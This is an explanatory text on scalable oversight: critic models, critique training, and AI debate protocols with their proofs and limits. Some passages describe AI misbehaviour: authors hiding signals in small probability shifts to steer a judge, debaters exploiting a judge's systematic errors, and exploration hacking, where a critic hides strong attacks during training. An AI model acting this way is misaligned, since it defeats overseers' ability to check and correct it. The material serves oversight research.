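Prompting relies on habits a model already has, but training can change those habits. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques written by people. The models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and also critiqued such summaries.

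To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked human labelers to find as many faults as they could in each summary. Some labelers worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had hidden a flaw. Labelers who saw the model's critiques produced about 50% more critiques. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers who worked alone.

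Those extra critiques could have been bad ones that the labelers accepted too easily. The deliberately flawed summaries gave a partial check, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. These are still the opinions of the people who wrote the summaries. A person could also do the task in about ten minutes, so the result may not carry over to work that a person can't judge at all.

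Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the faults it is able to detect. They compared three abilities, using pairs of answers to the same question:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the answer chosen when the model gives each one a probability of being flawed and the lower probability wins.
- **Critique:** the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes a critique of each one and a person picks the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

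Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the task is to pick a good one from two. A model that always distinguishes good answers from bad will succeed 75% of the time, because it fails only when both are bad. If a person picks using the model's critiques, the critiques explain the flaw in only half of the bad answers, and the person guesses when neither critique shows a flaw, the success rate is 62.5%. The 12.5-point gap measures the effect of flaws the model can detect but doesn't explain.

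On summaries, the models were better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. They were also better at discrimination on a logic puzzle, but better at critique on addition and a reading test. The measure slightly favours critique, because the model can raise an objection it has little confidence in and leave the person to decide whether it is valid.

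A model may leave a flaw unstated for several reasons. Its verdict may depend on clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor. A model trained to imitate people is also unlikely to write a criticism that no labeler would have written, and some problems may be hard to put into words. This is a reason for users to ask for a probability that the work is wrong as well as a list of faults, and to look further if the probability is high but no listed fault is convincing.

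### Training on planted bugs

Two years later, CriticGPT added reinforcement learning, using the planted bugs and contractors' ratings described earlier. To keep the bugs subtle, McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

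The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. The reviewers tended to write fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. They were typical of the people OpenAI was paying for this work, but the researchers thought better reviewers surely existed.

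The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but still often. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and seldom added any. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims. Because the reviewers could run the code, they could reject bad comments in a way that a user without programming knowledge couldn't.

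A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search forces the model to start a comment by quoting part of the program, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

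reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. The shorter one ranks higher when λ is 0.1, by 1.2 to 0.9, but the longer one ranks higher when λ is 0.3, by 1.9 to 1.6. A user who can test each complaint in a minute would want the higher setting. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people rating a model's training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection at each setting.

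CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model that worked mostly on short pieces of code, while critics can now run programs and read many files. CriticGPT's scores and those from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how many faults a current critic will find. Critics probably still make false complaints, though, since most of the complaints in Song's experiment with a much newer model matched no planted error.

### Rewarding the critic for a successful revision

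Human ratings are expensive and reward whatever looks right to the rater. A newer approach gives the critique to the model that wrote the answer, lets it revise, and rewards the critic if the revised answer is right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics this way on mathematics problems with known answers, and found that critics trained with the obvious rewards developed bad habits.

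A reward of 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise made critics too conservative. They seldom spoiled right answers but fixed few wrong ones. Subtracting the correctness of the first answer from this reward gave similar results, unsurprisingly, since the subtracted amount is the same whatever the critic writes. A reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for a wrong revision made critics too aggressive.

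Suppose, for example, that an author gets 80 of 100 problems right. When a critic objects to its answers, it can fix 6 of the 20 wrong ones but makes 16 of the 80 right ones wrong.

| Critic's policy | Right after revision, and total reward if only this counts | Total reward with the bonus for corrections | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 16.0 | 80 |
| Objects to everything | 70 | 18.8 | 20 |
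| Objects only to wrong answers | 86 | 22.0 | 100 |

The last policy earns the most under either reward, but a critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones has to choose between the first two. Such a critic earns more by always approving under the plain reward and more by always objecting under the bonus, even though constant objection lowers the author's accuracy by ten points. The critic learns nothing from the 14 wrong answers that the author can't repair, because the reward is zero whether it objects or not.

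Xi and colleagues therefore split the critic's training into two stages. In the first, the critic judges the author's answer and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key, regardless of what the author does next. In the second, it earns 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right. A penalty in the second stage also discourages it from drifting far from the first-stage model. The author's weights stay fixed throughout.

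In a test on a set of competition mathematics problems, the author and critic both started from the same small base model, Qwen2.5-3B. Without a critic, the author got 36.9% of the problems right.

| Training of the critic | Right after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision | 46.1% | 69.3% |
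| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, with nothing in the second to preserve verdicts | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Skipping the first stage lowers accuracy by only one point, so rewarding correct verdicts seems to matter more than having a separate stage for it. The training also helps a critic on problems unlike those it trained on, but by less. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of university-level theorem problems rose from 19.4% to 21.4%.

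### Filtering the advice of a weak critic

The critic can also be much weaker than the author. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak model may be able to point out a missing condition or an unchecked case in a problem it couldn't solve. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters criticise the answers of one with 8 billion to 60 competition mathematics problems. The weaker model solved 24 problems by itself, and the stronger one solved 43. The stronger model solved 45 after revising its answers with the weaker one's critiques.

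The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, where a different pair of models improved from 61.6% to 72.1%. But the comparison doesn't include a revision without a critique, so the second attempt alone may account for some of the improvement. Another part of the experiment provides slight evidence of this. The researchers allowed 16 attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them was right. They also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where any existed. With these harmful critiques, the stronger model still succeeded on 88.0% of the instructions, compared with 77.8% when it answered 16 times without critiques. On hard science questions, however, the harmful critiques removed the whole benefit.

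On-policy critique distillation turns such critiques into training data for the author, so that it no longer needs a critic once training ends. For each question, the current author writes several answers, the weak critic comments on each, and the author revises. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful as advice and the revised answer is right. It then trains a copy of the author that hasn't seen the critique, moving its probabilities for each next word closer to those of a copy that has. In the next round, the updated author writes new answers with new mistakes, and the critic comments on those.

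Average accuracy on the instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions that Jin and colleagues had kept out of the training, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The reported gain on those questions comes from the best of ten rounds, chosen using the test questions themselves, so it overstates the gain a user could count on.

### What a successful revision verifies

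Both methods check the revised answer but not whether the fault the critic described is real. A critic might tell the author that the file program has unclear error messages and needs a careful rewrite. If the author rewrites everything and happens to use a safer path check, the critic gets the full reward for a complaint unrelated to the fault. A critic that correctly identifies the path check as the fault gets nothing if the author fails to fix it.

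A correct revision can follow a critique that is vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. Jin and colleagues recognised this problem, which is why the filter in critique distillation has a second half. But a relevant critique can still be false. In the first stage of *Critique-RL*, a critic can likewise earn its reward by giving the right verdict for the wrong reason.

Another of their results shows that a critique can help even when it wasn't written for the answer it is attached to. They took a critique that had led from a wrong answer to a right one and attached it to the answering model's other answers to the same question. On the science questions, the reused critique scored 92.4% over 16 attempts, compared with 90.4% for critiques written for each answer. The researchers take this as evidence that good advice transfers. It could also mean that some critiques reveal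 the correct answer, which would help every attempt at a multiple-choice question without identifying a fault in any of them.

The reward also requires ground truth for the training tasks. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and software can check whether a reply follows an instruction about its length. Nobody has an equivalent for a long security analysis or a new proof, so a critic for such work has to learn on tasks that people can check and then apply what it learns to tasks they can't. On those tasks, a user who reads the critique still doesn't know whether it is true.

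### A critic that made the results worse

Using a critic whose advice nobody checks can be worse than using no critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software searches for a good prediction model for a dataset. In each of eight rounds, a language model read the results so far, commented on them and named the next candidate to try from a pool of 96. The search always kept the best candidate it had found. A comparison search picked its eight candidates at random.

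With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the guided search did worse than the random one on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03 in AUC (the chance that a prediction model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). On the worst dataset, the guided search reached 0.68 and the random one 0.93. Even perfect guidance would have gained less than 0.01 on any dataset, because random search already did nearly as well as possible. The losses largely disappeared on the three datasets that the researchers retried with 250 candidates and 20 rounds.

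Random mistakes do almost no harm in this kind of search, since a random suggestion is no worse than searching without a critic. Consistent mistakes caused the damage. In one run, the critic praised a strong candidate in every round while proposing steadily worse alternatives to it. In a simplified model of the search, the critic picks the best of *m* random candidates with probability *q*, wastes the round with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. Each round is worth 1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − β random picks on average. A critic that finds the best of three in 20% of rounds and wastes half of them gives 0.9, so random search is better. The value must be above 1 for the critic to help, but that doesn't guarantee it will.

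Stronger critics mostly did less harm, but larger models weren't always better critics. A model with 14 billion parameters stayed within about 0.01 of random search on six datasets, while one with 70 billion did worse than random search on five of the six, by up to 0.03. Asking the small critic to reason step by step reduced the harm but didn't reliably eliminate it. In these experiments, the model gave its criticism and its next choice in a single response, so the results don't show whether the criticism was bad or the model drew the wrong conclusion from sound criticism.

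Du and colleagues also tried ignoring the critic for one round whenever its last suggestion had failed to improve on the best result. On six datasets, this safeguard turned an average loss of 0.005 into a gain of 0.0005, roughly the same as having no critic. It works because the search measures every suggestion, but a user with one critique of one program has no such running score.

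## Running a debate: the rules, the proofs and what they assume

A user who receives a critique still has to decide whether it is right. In a debate, the author and the critic answer each other until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

### The game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. One side gains exactly what the other loses. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but without an independent test of honesty the two models could agree on a consistent set of lies.

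"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it never covers the beaches or the weather, and it ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A model that changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses. If both models play well, they pursue the line of argument that decides the answer, and the judge can ignore the rest.

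Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

### Finding one wrong entry among 1,024

Suppose an accountant needs the total of 1,024 expense claims. Checking one claim against its receipts takes ten minutes, so checking them all would take about 170 hours. The author says the total is £500,090. The critic has read every receipt, so it knows the true total is £500,000.

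The rules require the author to state the total of each half of the list. The author gives £260,000 for claims 1 to 512 and £240,090 for claims 513 to 1,024, and the judge checks that they add up to £500,090. Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, and the critic says it is the second. The author then has to split those 512 claims into two groups of 256 and state both totals, and the critic again picks out a wrong one. After ten halvings, one claim remains. The author has said that claim 901 is for £180, but the judge opens the receipts and finds £90, so the author loses.

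The judge has done ten small additions and checked one claim. A list of about a million claims would need only ten more halvings. An author whose total is right can state true figures at every step, so the debate ends at a claim that matches its receipts, whichever half the critic names. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers in a huge range. At the end, the judge tests whether a single number is prime.

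The author must not be able to change a figure after stating it. Otherwise it could move the missing £90 to whichever half the critic had not named. Irving and colleagues found that commitment helped the honest player in a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns revealing. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar.

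### What a single critique can settle

A critic with only one message would struggle to prove that the expense total is wrong. It could say that the total is £90 too high, but the judge would have to add up all 1,024 claims to confirm this. It could say that claim 901 is for £90, which the judge could confirm in ten minutes. But this wouldn't show that the total is wrong, because the author never said anything about claim 901. The critic can show where the error is only because the debate forces the author to commit to totals for smaller and smaller groups of claims.

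A single critique is enough when it can point to something the judge can check alone. Checking the file program doesn't require a debate, for example, because one request for `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` exposes the bug.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe the difference. They replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y". The author chooses x and the critic chooses y.

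| What the judge reads | Formula | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P | Does claim 901 match its receipts? |
| One message | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Does this Sudoku have a solution? The message is a completed grid. |
| An answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Is there a program x that handles every request y safely? |
| A number of turns that can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Is this the total of 2ⁿ entries? |

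PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem in the 2018 paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns produces the right answer.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the example, the critic had read every receipt, so it did the 170 hours of work instead of the judge. For a list of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge that never errs and that the designer can choose to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy. A human judge may prefer a false statement they already believe to a sound argument against it. They may also have to rule on one inference from a proof thousands of pages long, in vocabulary they have never seen, and the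 paper leaves open how reliably people could do that.

### When the critic cannot find the fault

Now suppose that neither side has read the receipts, but a statistical test too technical for the judge to assess has convinced the critic that the total is too high. The author states two half-totals. The critic is sure that one is wrong but doesn't know which. If there is one wrong claim and the critic guesses at every step, it reaches that claim once in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, the judge sees the critic's objection lead to a correct claim.

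This is the obfuscated argument described at the start. The judge can't fix the problem by siding with a critic who insists there is a fault somewhere, because a critic could say that about a correct total too.

A computer could read 1,024 sets of receipts, but some searches are too long for any computer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example credited to Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The author claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. To name a range that does, the critic would have to find a factor. Obfuscated arguments had arisen unprompted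 in earlier experiments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that training could lead debaters towards them.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by dropping the halving. The author writes out its whole computation in steps that the judge could check one at a time. The critic can stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong, and the judge then checks only that step. For the expense claims, the author would list all 1,024 amounts with a running total. A critic with access to the receipts can find the false line by checking each line against them in order.

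Some steps depend on human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version of the protocol for such cases:

1. The author states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number. The protocol combines the two numbers and uses the result to decide the step according to the author's probability.
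3. If the critic objects, the judge samples the judgement many times. The author loses if its probability is too far from the result.
4. If the critic never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

The shared random number deals with a weakness that Irving and colleagues had left open. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest author could choose events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely outcome. With the shared number, neither side controls the outcome of a step.

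The protocol guarantees that if the answer is yes, an author who follows the rules wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever the critic does. More generally, whichever side has the right answer has the higher expected payoff, even when its computing time is limited. Elasky and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a dishonest debater gains nothing from exponentially greater resources.

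The main condition is that small errors in the individual judgements can't change the final answer much, a sensitivity measured by a constant K. With *d* = 150K, the judge tolerates an error of about 1/(4*d*) in a disputed probability and takes 192*d*² log 100 samples to estimate that probability. For K = 1, that is nearly 20 million samples or more, depending on the base of the logarithm. The proof's sample count doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but nobody could ask a person that many times.

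The other drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the protocol to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Under the protocol, an author can't argue that a huge number has no factors, because it could never finish writing out the checks. This requirement rules out the obfuscated argument, but it also rules out true claims whose complete argument is too long to write.

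### Giving probabilities instead of finding the fault

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the splitting but doesn't require the critic to locate an error. The author is the prover and the critic is the estimator.

1. The author answers the question, and the critic gives a probability for the claim.
2. The author breaks the claim into *q* subclaims. It also says whether the critic's latest probability was too high, about right or too low.
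3. The critic gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines the marks into a result for the larger claim.
5. The author gains if this result shows an error in the direction it named, and loses if it shows the opposite. The critic gets the reverse.
6. The author chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

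With *k* rounds left to play, the author's reward is

ρ⁻ᵏ × *s* × (M − *p*)

where *p* is the critic's earlier probability, M is 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and *s* is −1, 0 or 1 for "too high", "about right" or "too low". Suppose the critic gave a claim 97%, but its later probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. An author who said "too high" gains 0.37 on average, times the factor ρ⁻ᵏ. That factor makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so catching the critic late makes up for earlier losses. The author also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from the critic's first probability agrees with its answer.

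The expense claims show how this counters an obfuscated argument. They are divided into 32 blocks of 32, and exactly one block total is wrong, but neither side can tell which. The critic gives the overall total almost no chance of being right and each block a 1/32 chance of being the wrong one. The author then has to pick a block where the critic's probability is badly off. It will probably pick a correct block, where the critic's probability is off by only 1/32, so it gains almost nothing. If it splits that block in the same way, the error shrinks to at most 1/1,024. The author has also lost its initial reward because the critic gave the overall total such a low probability.

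A dishonest critic could use the same method against a correct total by claiming that the total is wrong and shifting its probability for every block by 1/32, without being far off on any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

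For example, an author might claim that most published studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. The claim is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An exact total of 32 blocks has ρ = 32, because one wrong block makes the total wrong.

The theorem has two parts. In both, *d* is the number of levels of splitting.

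- **Completeness:** if the author can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any critic.
- **Soundness:** for every author there is a critic that limits the author's average reward to (share of its answers that are right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is an error that a larger critic can make as small as desired.

The second part doesn't require stability, so an author can't win by making a fragile argument. However, the protocol also rejects true claims when the author can find only fragile arguments for them. A formal proof is fragile because one bad step invalidates it, and so is a claim that none of 200 lines of code contains a security fault. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate could handle the parts that depend on uncertain evidence. For code, an author could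 supply overlapping tests so that its argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

A corollary applies the theorem to training. At a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the author commits to a strategy first and the other player responds as well as possible, the author's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε. The conditions about stability and answerable subclaims may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. For a 95% guarantee, ε is 1%, so with ρ = 4 and three levels, they may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

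The critic in the theorem is also hard to obtain. Its size grows with 2³𐞥, a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so an author can use only a few subclaims at each step. The proof shows that such a critic exists by describing a procedure that would need to know the true answers, so nobody could run it to build one. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof that three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

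### Testing whether an argument is fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. One debater, the author, splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, the critic, then calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the author loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation, for the author to defend. After *d* levels, the judge checks the last subclaim.

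Sensitivity here is the same quantity as stability in prover-estimator debate. Suppose an author claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If that claim is false, the author must have counted at least 17 of the 66 wrongly, so a critic that checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the author says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would reverse the majority. The critic would have to check all 50, and with a limit of 4 the author loses immediately.

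An author that gives a right answer and has a sufficiently stable argument for it always wins. An author that gives a wrong answer loses each debate with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever it does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so 191 debates would expose a wrong answer with 95% probability. If every claim has 99 parts, a complete check would cover 970,299 parts.

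Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's right strategy depends on the author's. The new guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable when each side has a dominant strategy.

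The protocol does not reduce the work of checking the expense claims. Each total depends on both of its halves, so the sensitivity is 2. Choosing a half at random at each of ten halvings finds the wrong claim once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about the claims only by looking them up. To be right 95% of the time, the critic and judge together would need at least 922 look-ups. In the 2018 result the judge looks up only one claim, which is consistent with this bound because the critic has already read all of them.

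| Protocol | What the critic does | Which arguments it covers | The 1,024 expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Names a false part | Any in PSPACE, if the critic can always find a false part | Ten halvings and one check by the judge |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Stops at a false step | Those the author can write out in full | 1,024 lines for the critic to read and one check by the judge |
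| Prover-estimator debate | Gives probabilities for the parts | Stable ones | An honest author's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2,048 |
| Li and colleagues | Measures sensitivity and picks a part at random | Stable ones | A 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the error in each debate |

For stable arguments, the critic needs little insight and may not always be necessary. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that verifies some computations of this kind with a single author and no critic.

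### What a correct verdict leaves out

All these theorems concern the verdict, but the judge reads the whole transcript and may come to believe other things from it. For example, an author could defend the file program with true arguments that lead to the right verdict, but choose the ones that also make the user more likely to buy a particular company's software.

Holland and colleagues show mathematically how an author could do this in doubly-efficient debate. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the author's probabilities, about 0.17 percentage points when K = 1. An author could report 50.1% instead of 50% at many steps to signal one thing and 49.9% to signal another, without giving the critic an objection it could win. Each step carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the shift quadruples the information. As a partial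 remedy, they have the critic also look for errors that persist in one direction over many steps. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signal they studied.

A further objection is that the proofs show that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy, but not that a model can learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that don't know in advance what the judge accepts as proof. The debaters must infer this from verdicts on a series of different questions, without ever seeing the true answers. In some cases that Lechner and colleagues construct, opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic raises objections that will produce an informative verdict, even if they won't win.

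Wrong verdicts can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples. In ordinary learning, a good learner's mistakes eventually exceed the number of wrong labels by only a small proportion. In debate, some problems can be learned with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts lead to at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. If *d* is 10 and the judge gets 50 of 1,000 debates wrong, the learner could make hundreds of mistakes. These are worst cases, and the results don't show how often real tasks resemble them.

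A judge's systematic errors are worse than random ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. In the expense claims example, suppose the judge always misreads the receipts for claim 901 as £180. An author that wants to overstate the total puts the whole £90 overstatement in that claim. The critic correctly names the false half ten times, which leads the judge to claim 901. An error on one claim in 1,024 is enough for the author to win every time, and repeating the debate doesn't help. If the judge misread claims at random, several readings of claim 901 would usually show the correct amount.

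Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries of varied judges as a possible remedy for the bias, but a jury can help only if its members don't all share it. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what the models can say, for example with a word limit.

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and sensitivity define the right answer as whatever follows from the judge's rulings on the smallest claims, so they don't cover systematic errors. They guarantee at most that a long argument agrees with those rulings, and someone still has to establish that the rulings are true.

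### What a safety case needs besides debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for a system that debate has trained to do AI research inside a company. One copy of the system answers the developers' questions. Another works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and loses everything else when the developers reset the centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

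1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. Debaters that play those strategies give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate doesn't rise above ε after deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Proofs about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim. To support that claim, the sketch also assumes that people's rulings reliably reward correct answers and that obfuscated arguments don't win. The assumption about obfuscated arguments relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished at the time and requires arguments to be stable.

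The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that rewards don't reinforce them. A critic might never use a strong line of attack, to keep people from learning about it. Its results would then look like those of a critic with no better attack to find. UK AISI lists several possible ways to detect this, including interpretability tools that look for signs of unexplored strategies, but says nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

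For the third claim, the sketch requires debates about the system's answers and actions to continue after deployment, with regular retraining on the results. The developers would put a research paper through several debates and use it only if it passed all of them. The fourth claim limits the approach to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next retraining. A bound on the error rate is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a single program, because they can't tell from it whether that program is one of the errors.

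UK AISI doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. It hopes to combine debate with other evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings.

### What the proofs require of the critic

None of the proofs requires the critic to have different weights from the author. Irving and colleagues want the two sides to be about equally strong, since a much stronger author could tell lies that the critic can't refute. They recommend using the same weights for both as an easy way to do this. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, so that the two become one agent competing against itself. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, the critic consists largely of repeated calls to the author.

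The critic needs a reason to object, which the opposed rewards supply, and enough ability to play its part. In the 2018 game, it has to know which half-total is wrong, and in doubly-efficient debate it has to recognise a false step. Sharing weights with its opponent can leave the critic without this ability, as when one model missed the faulty path check in both roles. Such failures don't contradict the theorems, which assume a critic that would notice the error.

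Even if the critic in Li and colleagues' protocol misreads claim 901 just as the author did, it can still expose the error, because it chooses what to check at random and the judge opens the receipts. If a claim that rests on two thirds of the published studies is wrong, one random check has about a one in four chance of finding a false study. For the expense claims, the chance is one in 1,024.

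## Checking whether the critique is true

Suppose an author model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are flawed. A critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. It therefore raises 26 objections, 8 to flawed answers and 18 to sound ones, so only 31% of its objections are right. A user who acted on all of them would redo 18 sound answers and might spoil some of them.

Now suppose someone checks the 26 objections and confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. On average, 7.2 right and 3.6 wrong objections survive. Precision rises from 31% to 67%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%. Recall can't rise at this stage because the check covers only the critic's objections, not the two flawed answers the critic missed.

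The same calculation can be done in odds, starting at 1 to 9 that an answer is flawed. The critic objects to flawed answers four times as often as to sound ones, so an objection multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9. The check confirms 90% of right objections and 20% of wrong ones, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 2 to 1. To reach 90% precision while still confirming 90% of right objections, the check could confirm only about 4% of wrong ones.

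The second multiplication is valid only if the checker doesn't share the critic's misconceptions. One that does might confirm 60% of the wrong objections instead of 20%, and precision would then be 40%. Precision also depends on the author's error rate. If half of the 100 answers were flawed, 80% of the same critic's objections would be right without any check.

An objection counts as right here if the answer is flawed, even if the critic gives the wrong reason. The user therefore needs to check the critic's reason as well as the verdict.

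### What each check can establish

Cross-session critique usually leaves this step to the user. There are five main ways to do it.

| Check | What it can establish | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test or counterexample | The work gives a wrong result in that case | Nobody knows the right result, or the user can't reproduce the conditions |
| Match a quotation to its source | The quoted words or code are there | The dispute is about what they mean |
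| Let the author reply | Facts that the critic overlooked, if someone confirms them | The author defends its work or gives in without looking |
| Ask another model | A further reader accepts the complaint | The models share a blind spot |
| Have a person decide | The complaint matters for what the work is meant to do | The person can't follow it, or has too many to read |

If the file program returns `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, the complaint about the path check is true, whichever model made it. If the program refuses, the user knows only that it handles this request safely.

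A test can itself be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found this with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Two models wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved the programs, but they failed the test. In an early experiment with this collection, judges in debates seemed to approve 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. They then had language models audit all 1,140 tasks, and the models flagged problems in 646.

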